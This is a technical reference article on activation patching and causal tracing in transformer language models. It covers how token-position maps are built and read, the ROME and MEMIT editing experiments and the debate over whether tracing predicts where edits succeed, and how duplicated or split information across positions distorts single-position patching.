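# Token positions in activation patching and causal tracing

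## How activation patching works and what it assumes about token positions

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a language model affect its output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one state with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards the answer to the first prompt, the copied state affected that answer. Causal tracing repeats this operation across a whole model, usually on prompts that state a fact, to map where the model uses that fact. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique, and note that "causal tracing" sometimes means patching in general and sometimes only one way of damaging the second prompt.

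A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position in the sequence. Patching maps label every state by layer and token position, so a typical finding is that a fact about the Eiffel Tower has its effect at the last token of the name, in the middle layers. This labeling treats a token position as a place that can hold information. That is reasonable for an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, because of how it lays out its computation.

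### The transformer as a grid

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw that computation as a grid, with token positions along one axis, layers along the other, and a vector at every crossing. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token in that slot. In GPT-style models the embedding also includes a vector for the position itself; newer models usually feed position in through attention instead. Every layer then adds two contributions:

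$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from the layer's attention and $m$ from its MLP, a small two-layer network. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction of the next token from the vector at the last position.

Each layer adds to the vector at a token position instead of replacing it, so each position has a running total, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but components read from it and write to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

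Of the two kinds of component, only attention can move information between positions, which matters a good deal for position maps. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately, so it can only transform what that position already holds. An attention head gives each position a set of weights over the positions it can attend to, mixes their contents according to those weights, and writes the result into that position's stream. If the word "Tower" influences what the model predicts after "is in", attention must have carried that influence across, either in one step or through positions in between.

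Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it, use a causal mask that lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A change to the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ can therefore affect only the states in higher layers at position $i$ and later. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of a patch, which leaves every state outside that region at its unpatched value. The mask also makes states before the first altered token identical in both runs, so copying them changes nothing, and *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) drops those positions from its analysis.

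### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The researcher records the output.
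3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen site the researcher overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation proceeds normally from the altered state.

If "Paris" gains probability in the patched run, the state at that site was enough to restore some of the clean behaviour. The patched run is then repeated for every site. A 12-token prompt in a 36-layer model needs 432 patched runs, so studies limit the number of examples or layers they test. Curth and colleagues use 30 examples per configuration where they can find that many, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, patches every fifth layer and the second-to-last one.

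Researchers can copy the whole residual-stream vector or only what the attention or the MLP contributed at that layer. A single MLP contribution tends to be small, so researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a window of five layers by default. Each cell on the resulting map then covers several layers but only one token position, so the map locates effects less precisely by layer than by position.

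There are two common ways to make the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues keep the prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda prefer to swap the subject for a related one with the same number of tokens. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on real text. In their example from GPT-2 small, an attention head that normally detects a repeated name largely loses its attention pattern under noise.

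A replacement prompt also lets the researcher choose what to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as their base prompt. Patching from the same sentence in Italian would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. Patching does not detect anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that both ask for a location, so a blank cell on the map may mean only that the prompts did not differ in what that cell holds.

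### Measuring the effect

Let $P_{\text{clean}}$, $P_{\text{corr}}$ and $P_{\text{patch}}$ be the probabilities of the clean answer in the three runs. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the total effect of the corruption. Meng and colleagues define the indirect effect of a state as the part that the patch wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{patch}} - P_{\text{corr}}$$

Hase and colleagues divide this by the total effect, which puts prompts of different difficulty on one scale:

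$$\text{IE}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P_{\text{patch}} - P_{\text{corr}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The indirect effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The normalised effect is 0.4 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, meaning the patch restored half of the probability lost to the corruption. For a fact the model knows less well, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the indirect effect is only 0.1, but the normalised effect is again 0.5. An average of raw effects therefore gives more weight to facts the model was confident about. The normalised effect is unreliable when the corruption hardly changes the output, because the denominator is then close to zero. Curth and colleagues avoid this by keeping only examples in which the altered prompt changes the model's top prediction.

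Both formulas also work with other measures of performance, and the choice of measure can change the results. Models compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, then convert the logits nonlinearly to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They therefore recommend the logit difference, which is the clean answer's logit minus the corrupted answer's, as do Zhang and Nanda. If a model has only two possible answers and gives the clean one a probability of 0.99 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the patched run, the normalised effect is about 0.09 in probabilities and about 0.26 in logit differences. A researcher looking for minor contributors could miss this site when using probabilities but find it when using logit differences. Logit differences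 can mislead too, because a patch that only lowers the logit for "Rome" raises the difference without raising the logit for "Paris".

### Restoring clean states and inserting corrupted ones

The patching described so far copies a clean state into the corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite operation, noising, copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. The two operations can identify different token positions as important.

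Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where an MLP neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Restoring only one word's embedding does nothing, because the other word is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output at the position of "Peace" brings back the answer. A denoising map would therefore show a single site, at "Peace", although half of the information came from the position before it. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, as well as the attention head and the neuron, because damaging any one of them breaks the behaviour.

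When token positions carry redundant information, restoring activations reveals more than corrupting them. If either of two positions is enough to produce the answer, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still supplies the information.

The word "sufficient" needs some care here because a restored state already reflects the clean versions of everything that fed into it, as the Nobel example shows, and the rest of the model can still act on it. A site can do well under denoising and still fail a stricter test badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this test, which replaces the activations of every component *outside* the chosen set with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

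### Five conditions behind a position map

Reading a patching map by token position assumes that the information a task needs sits in states that can be identified by position. Papers on patching have questioned parts of this assumption one at a time. The five conditions below are this reference's own way of dividing it, not an established list.

1. Each position has its own state.
2. The same index plays the same role in both runs.
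3. The information is concentrated in few positions.
4. The information does not bypass the patched state by another route.
5. The model computes each position's state once.

The architecture of an ordinary autoregressive transformer guarantees that each token position has its own state and that each state is computed only once. Whether token indices match across prompts depends on how the researcher builds the prompts. Researchers have to test whether the relevant information is concentrated at the patched position and whether no other path bypasses it, because the architecture doesn't make either more likely.

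Each token position has its own vector, but that vector may hold information about other tokens. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors "embeddings" partly because they believe the residual stream often reserves room for such information. By the middle layers, the state at "Tower" may hold information from "Eiffel", and the state at "in" may hold information from both. Knowing a state's position therefore tells a researcher little about what the state contains. Recurrent models carry the past forward in one fixed-size memory, so their states are also less clearly tied to individual positions.

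Token positions match automatically when the corruption is noise, because both runs use the same tokens, but researchers have to align them when the runs use different prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* damages inputs in four ways, and two of them, dropping material and adding distractors, change the number of tokens. The study excludes both from its patching analysis because position 9 in one run no longer corresponds to position 9 in the other. Equal length is necessary but not sufficient. If position 9 holds a verb in one prompt and a place name in the other, the patch will run without error, but the result will be hard to interpret.

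The usual sweep changes one site at a time, so it assumes that the effect is concentrated at single sites. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating ordinary causal tracing as the special case $S = 1$ of a search for the best set of up to $S$ components. Suppose an answer requires clean information at three positions together. Restoring each position alone may then score close to zero, while patching all three together scores close to one. The single-site map would look empty, which is easy to mistake for evidence that those positions do not matter.

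In every layer, attention lets a position read from any earlier one, so information can leave a position at several depths and by several paths. Curth and colleagues point out that if restoring the altered token's state at a middle layer recovers the original prediction, either the information has not yet moved on, or the final position reads it directly from there in a later layer. Both mechanisms produce the same bright cell in a heatmap. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because the information may have left that position in an earlier layer, or unpatched positions may still be passing the corrupted version to the output. Models can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70 per cent of the effect of a disrupted one, which would make the original component look less than a third as important as it is. Path patching, which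 lets a patch affect only one chosen downstream component, can separate some of these cases, but it requires many more runs.

The causal mask ensures that each state is computed only once, because adding tokens at the end of a text leaves all earlier states unchanged. A layer and a position therefore identify exactly one vector. Some newer models need a third coordinate for the step or pass, since masked diffusion models revise all positions over many steps and looped models send the same positions through the same layers repeatedly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds the familiar effect at the last subject token in diffusion models. Models that reason in latent thoughts present a different problem because they feed back continuous vectors in place of written tokens, so each of these positions has an index but no word to indicate what it represents.

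### Information in activations and knowledge in weights

A position map, even one that meets all five conditions, describes activations, the states a model computes afresh for each prompt. Where the model stores a fact between prompts is a separate question about its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The two are easy to confuse because a claim like "the fact is at layer 15, at the last subject token" seems to describe both.

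A layer's MLP uses the same weights at every token position, so the weights themselves have no position. A patching map can show the positions where using those weights affects the output, but it cannot show that a fact is stored at a position.

Meng and colleagues first traced activations, then tested their hypothesis about where facts are stored by changing an MLP's weights with an editing method called ROME. Edits at the traced layers worked well, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Hase and colleagues checked the link fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalls correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should succeed best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact, but it did not. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this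 only to 94.8 per cent. They conclude that tracing shows where a forward pass carries information, not where an edit will work best. The evidence for token position is somewhat better than the evidence for layer, because ROME performs better on average when it targets the last subject token than when it targets another token. However, Hase and colleagues say that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence than this comparison of averages.

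Rewording gives a simpler reason for caution. In a few hand-picked examples, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence around the name. Rephrasing a question does not change the model's weights, so the place where a fact is stored should not change either.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a module may also show a large effect because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights encode little of the ability being studied. They instead keep the prompt fixed and copy weights, rather than activations, from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it came from. In their experiments, the components whose weights best restored the internal signal for following an instruction included shallow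 ones, while attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed that signal. The method needs two versions of one model and can locate only what differs between them.

Activations are ambiguous in a similar way. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, distinguish states that carry the content of an answer from states that direct later layers to it. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, which continent a country lies in. They then altered the state at the end of the question along a direction that separated one requested country from another, after removing the component of that direction that tracked the continents. Reversing the state along this direction still changed the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. An ordinary patch at that position would have copied both the request and any continent information, so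 its indirect effect would have combined their contributions.

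## How causal tracing located facts at the last subject token

The idea that a language model recalls a fact at the end of the subject's name comes from one experiment. Meng and colleagues treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, a prompt containing the subject and the relation, and recorded the probability it gave to the object. They then obscured the subject with noise and looked for internal states that could restore the probability.

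### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Tracing a fact only makes sense if the model knows it, so Meng and colleagues first had GPT-2 XL continue prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they had assembled for the study. They kept the texts in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, cut each one just before the object, and sampled 1,000 of the results. On these prompts the model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27.0 per cent, so it could complete many of the facts without being very confident.

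The authors drew ten samples of Gaussian noise per prompt for the corrupted runs. The average probability fell to about 8.5 per cent, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the clean state at each layer and position, one at a time.

Meng and colleagues averaged over positions with the same role in the prompt, such as "last subject token". The prompts had different lengths, so an average over "position 4" would have mixed names, verbs and prepositions. The last subject token may be position 3 in one prompt and position 9 in another, so someone has to mark where the subject ends to find it.

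### The early site and the late site

Large effects appeared in two regions. The late site, in the last layers at the final position, was expected because the model produces its prediction there. The early site, at the last subject token, was the new finding. Restoring a single state there in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, even though every subject embedding was still noisy.

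Meng and colleagues also restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, in windows of ten layers.

| Restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One full state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Final position, centred on layer 32 | about 8 points |

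MLPs therefore dominate the early site and attention dominates the late one. A window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* objects that a result from such a window cannot show which single layer holds a fact. The best layer also varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective state at the last subject token for each prompt, the probability rose by about 11 points instead of 8.7, though choosing the maximum also picks up some noise.

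The researchers also tested why restoring clean states at the early site helps. They restored a state at the last subject token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values, so the restored state could not change them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. This suggests that a clean state in a low layer matters because the middle-layer MLPs convert it into something needed for the answer, and that in higher layers this conversion has already happened.

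Meng and colleagues proposed, based on these results, that each middle-layer MLP receives a vector identifying the subject and outputs properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the sum to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which matters for the later dispute about editing.

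The early site also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed. The last subject token is also the last token that receives noise, so its large effect might have had little to do with the subject. As a control, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the following token. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token.

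### Facts that do not follow the pattern

Some facts don't follow the average pattern, and Meng and colleagues show several. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Microsoft developed NTFS, a file system, the last letter of the acronym was decisive, as expected. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". In one of these last two cases, restoring the last subject token made the correct answer less likely.

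"Windows" and "Mitsubishi" already identify the company, so the model can look up the answer before the name is complete. "Madame" doesn't identify a particular person, but it presumably suggests a French setting, so the model may have guessed the right place without recalling anything about this woman. The sampling rule could not exclude such guesses, because it kept any prompt that the model completed correctly.

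In other traces, no token in the subject's name was decisive. In one, the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt to predict that the subject played the piano. Meng and colleagues give examples of these exceptions but do not report how many there were, so their results do not show what share of facts depends on a token other than the last subject token.

### How the answer reaches the final position

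Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but the answer still has to get from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed that movement by cutting the connections between positions. Their method, attention knockout, changes the mask that a layer adds to its attention scores:

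$$M_{rc}^{(l)} = -\infty$$

With this setting, position $r$ gives position $c$ an attention weight of zero in layer $l$, so attention in that layer cannot move information from $c$ to $r$. They blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because the information might otherwise move from $c$ to $r$ in the layer before or after. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model.

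Blocking attention from the final position to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. Part of the drop is an artefact, because these models perform worse whenever the final position cannot attend to the first position, whatever token is there. When attention to the first position was left intact, blocking the subject cut the probability by at most 40 per cent.

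Geva and colleagues also tested the last subject token directly by blocking all of the subject's positions except one and varying which one stayed open. In GPT-2 XL, the answer usually kept most of its probability when the last subject token stayed open, but typically lost between 50 and 100 per cent of it when an earlier one did. This may be because, under the causal mask, the last subject token is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name.

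They describe recall in three steps.

1. **The model enriches the subject.** Through the early and middle layers, the state at the last subject token comes to represent many attributes of the subject.
2. **The relation moves forward.** The final position takes in what the prompt is asking for.
3. **The final position extracts the answer.** Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's state.

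To test the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output layer to intermediate states to rank words for each state. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They measured what share of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the share at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final position. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token reduced the share by about 88 per cent, whereas switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Reading intermediate states through the output layer is only an approximation, especially in early layers, but the MLP result is consistent with the tracing experiment.

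For the extraction step, they checked whether the vector that attention adds at the final position already pointed to the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL it did so in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. Attention did more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject, since before extraction the correct attribute ranked on average around 1,000th in the subject's state, behind many other things the model associated with that subject.

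In the same experiment, extraction still occurred for 44.4 per cent of prompts, down from the original 68.2 per cent, when the final position could read only itself and the last subject token. Some of the drop may come from cutting off the first position. Blocking only the last subject token left extraction at 37.7 per cent, so other positions can evidently supply enough information for some answers.

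*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies one such contribution. Some attention heads at the end of the prompt read mainly from the relation tokens and promote many answers that fit the relation, regardless of the subject. For a question about a country's capital, such a head would raise the scores of capitals in general. Patching the strongest of these heads did not reduce average performance, which indicates that they do not depend on the subject even indirectly, although preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models. Causal tracing with noise on the subject would largely miss their contribution because it is nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs. The early site therefore shows where the model processes subject-specific information, but other parts of the model can also contribute to the final answer.

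### Turning the map into an edit

Meng and colleagues tested their causal tracing results with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one matrix in one MLP layer. This approach became known as locate-then-edit.

An MLP expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that links keys to values. The key $k$ is the vector that $W$ multiplies, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. They hypothesize that at the last subject token, the key represents the subject and the value represents what the model knows about it.

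To change the location of the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs a key for "Space Needle". The researchers run the name through the model after 50 short random texts $x_j$ and average the keys:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and the function $k$ takes the key at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the subject.

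Next, ROME searches for a value, a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that changing the tower's location does not also change what the model predicts it is. The weights stay fixed during this search.

The last step changes $W$ so that the new key produces the new value, while disturbing existing associations as little as possible:

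$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does elsewhere:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

For $k = k_*$, the fraction is one and the layer outputs exactly $v_*$. If the fraction is 0.05 for some other key, the output gets 5 per cent of the change. The altered matrix acts on every token in every text, but it has a large effect only where the key resembles $k_*$, which was collected at the last token of "Space Needle".

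Each of 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL inserted a false statement. The edits made the new object more likely than the true one in 100.0 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the model preferred the correct object 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted every fact, but it reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent.

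Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits with keys from different token positions and layers. Edits worked best with keys from the last subject token. Those using earlier or later tokens failed on reworded prompts, changed the model's answers about other subjects, or both. Across layers, success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to layer 17, where tracing had found the largest MLP effect. This agreement between tracing and editing was their main evidence that the model stores facts at the early site.

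Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, still takes its keys at the last subject token but spreads the change over several layers. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J and chose layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLPs removed most of the effect. For each layer they compute

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

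The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the difference between the desired values and what the old weights produce for those keys, and $C_0$ represents the associations to preserve. A larger $C_0$ protects old knowledge better but weakens the edits. The first of the six layers supplies a sixth of the required change at the last subject token. The algorithm then measures the remaining change, and the next layer supplies a fifth of it. This continues until the last layer supplies the remainder.

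After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the true one in 98.9 per cent of cases with the original prompts and 88.6 per cent with reworded prompts. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in sequence brought all three scores to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing between the two objects.

### Whether the traced layer predicts a good edit

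The agreement between tracing and editing was an agreement between averages, whereas Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact. They summarised each layer by its largest normalised effect at any token position. They then edited the fact at that layer and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

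An edit that raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 of GPT-J, the default layer for ROME. It was near zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in rewrite score, while the choice of layer explained nearly all of it. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing inside that range still changed them.

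These figures are limited because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure at that last layer. Success on reworded prompts varied more, but tracing did little better there. The choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. The negative result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

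Hase and colleagues also considered that inserting a false fact might be the wrong task for the comparison, so they tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Only the last task, which closely matches what causal tracing does, showed a noticeable relationship between tracing and editing, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* later found close agreement between tracing and editing across layers in one diffusion model and weak agreement in another.

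The rewording examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* raise a smaller doubt. Besides the shifts for the Eiffel Tower, the traced layer for the Space Needle's location in GPT-2 XL moved from 18 to 14 when the sentence changed from "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". In both versions, "Seattle" was already among the ten words closest to the intermediate state by layer 3, probably because of the word "downtown". *KnowledgeDebugger* tests only a few prompts, calls for a fuller study, and notes that the results tended to fall in a similar region. The examples are evidence against locating a fact in a single layer, but only weak evidence against locating it in a broad band of middle layers.

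In another of their examples, GPT-2 XL originally completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the top-ranked word around layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the model answered "Germany", which was already the top-ranked word at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its original place, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The edit seems instead to have added a strong signal that overrides the usual process. One example cannot establish this in general, but it fits Hase and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at others.

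### What the dispute leaves of the token position

The objections concern layers and storage. Hase and colleagues removed position from their main comparison by taking the largest effect across positions. They again found no positive relationship when they used only effects at the last subject token, but that analysis compares layers at a fixed position. Neither analysis tests whether the last subject token is a better place to intervene than another token. The *KnowledgeDebugger* examples also show only how the layer changes. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of MLP states at the last subject token.

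Part of the defence on layers is an experiment that came out shortly before the objection. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues edited different sets of MLP layers in GPT-J and got considerably worse results from late layers, where tracing effects were low, than from the layers chosen by tracing. Editing attention also worked worse than editing MLPs. They took this as confirmation that the causal analysis matters. These results support using average traces to find a broad region of layers, which is compatible with the finding that a trace for one fact does not identify the best layer for editing that fact.

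The original conjecture provides a second defence. If any middle MLP can store a fact equally well, the layer where the fact's causal tracing effect peaks should not determine where an edit succeeds. The residual stream makes this plausible, because a vector added at the last subject token in layer 5 or layer 15 can remain there until attention reads it. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, though they find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does serious damage. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at a layer is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

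Geva and colleagues also weaken the claim about storage. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, they found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge may therefore lie in the heads that read the subject's state, as well as in the MLPs that build it. Those heads would still read from the last subject token.

Three different interventions strengthen the evidence for the last subject token. Restoring the state there recovers the answer, blocking access to it removes the answer, and edits work best with keys taken from that token. All three findings concern short prompts about one property of a named entity. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) applied tracing and MEMIT to subject-verb-object statements that the model classifies as plausible or implausible. Tracing effects were larger at the last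 corrupted token than at the first, whether the noise was added to the subject, verb or object. The best token to edit could belong to any of the three.

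## When information is spread or duplicated across positions

Single-position patching suits short factual prompts because most of the information the model needs about the subject can be collected at the last subject token. Other information may be duplicated at two positions, or split between them with both parts needed. Patching one position at a time then gives misleading results, and the type of error depends on whether the researcher restores clean states or inserts corrupted ones.

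### Two copies, or two necessary parts

Suppose that at some layer only two token positions, A and B, carry the answer. Each may hold a copy, so that either is enough, or each may hold a different part, so that the model needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first arrangement as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate.

| Patch | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Recovers the whole answer | Recovers nothing |
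| Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Costs nothing | Costs the whole answer |
| Restore A and B together | Recovers the whole answer | Recovers the whole answer |
| Corrupt A and B together | Costs the whole answer | Costs the whole answer |

If positions A and B hold copies of the same information, a sweep that restores one position at a time shows the full effect at both. Each then looks like the only position that holds the answer, and their effects add up to 200 per cent of the total. A sweep that corrupts one position at a time shows no effect at either, as it would if both were irrelevant. If the answer instead requires the information at both positions, the restoring sweep shows no effect at either, and the corrupting sweep makes each look as if it holds the whole answer.

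Joint patching, which copies in the states of several positions at once, can tell these arrangements apart. Let $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ be the normalised indirect effects of restoring A, B and both. The interaction between them is

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

To measure how two positions interact, a researcher can take the recovery from patching both together and subtract the recovery from patching each one alone. If the positions hold copies of the same information, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If they hold different parts that are both necessary, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If each position independently contributes half the recovery, the result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a single-position map is accurate. The signs reverse when the researcher measures damage from corruption, because corrupting both copies does more damage than the two separate corruptions added together.

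When information is spread or duplicated across only two positions, running the sweep in both directions is enough to reveal it. This fails with three positions if the model needs any two of them. Restoring one position gives the model only one of the two it needs, and corrupting one still leaves it two, so neither sweep shows an effect and only patching positions jointly does.

Joint patching is hard to do exhaustively because even a 12-token prompt has 66 pairs of positions and 4,095 possible combinations at every layer. A greedy search, which adds the most useful position at each step, requires fewer tests, but the scores give no basis for choosing the first position if every position scores zero when restored alone. Large sets are also uninformative, since restoring the residual stream at all positions in one layer automatically reproduces the clean output. In practice, researchers often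 patch positions in groups, such as all the tokens of a name or several thought positions in a model that reasons in latent thoughts.

### Evidence of copies and necessary parts

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one at a time finds no cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that a model component may have a role even if intervening on it leaves the model's behaviour intact.

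Mueller also gives a reason not to worry too much about duplication. As of 2024, researchers had found backup components that take over when others are damaged, but no clear case in a large language model of components that duplicate one another while all are active. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Small contributions can still be missed if researchers keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold.

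Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, have since found partial copies at neighbouring token positions. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split them into two to six pieces, and measured how closely the late-layer state at the last piece resembled the state for the intact word. Corrupting all the intermediate pieces of a five-piece word together reduced the resemblance by up to 21 per cent. This was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from corrupting each piece alone, so testing the pieces one at a time would have underestimated the effect at about 13 per cent. The intermediate pieces pass information from the first piece to the last, and each partly compensates when others are corrupted.

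The model still combines the pieces of a word at the last piece. In six-piece words, restoring the last piece's state alone at layer 6 closed 80 per cent of the gap between a failed reconstruction and a successful one. This fits the importance of the last subject token, although Busigin and Pinter tested artificially split words, not names that the tokeniser normally splits.

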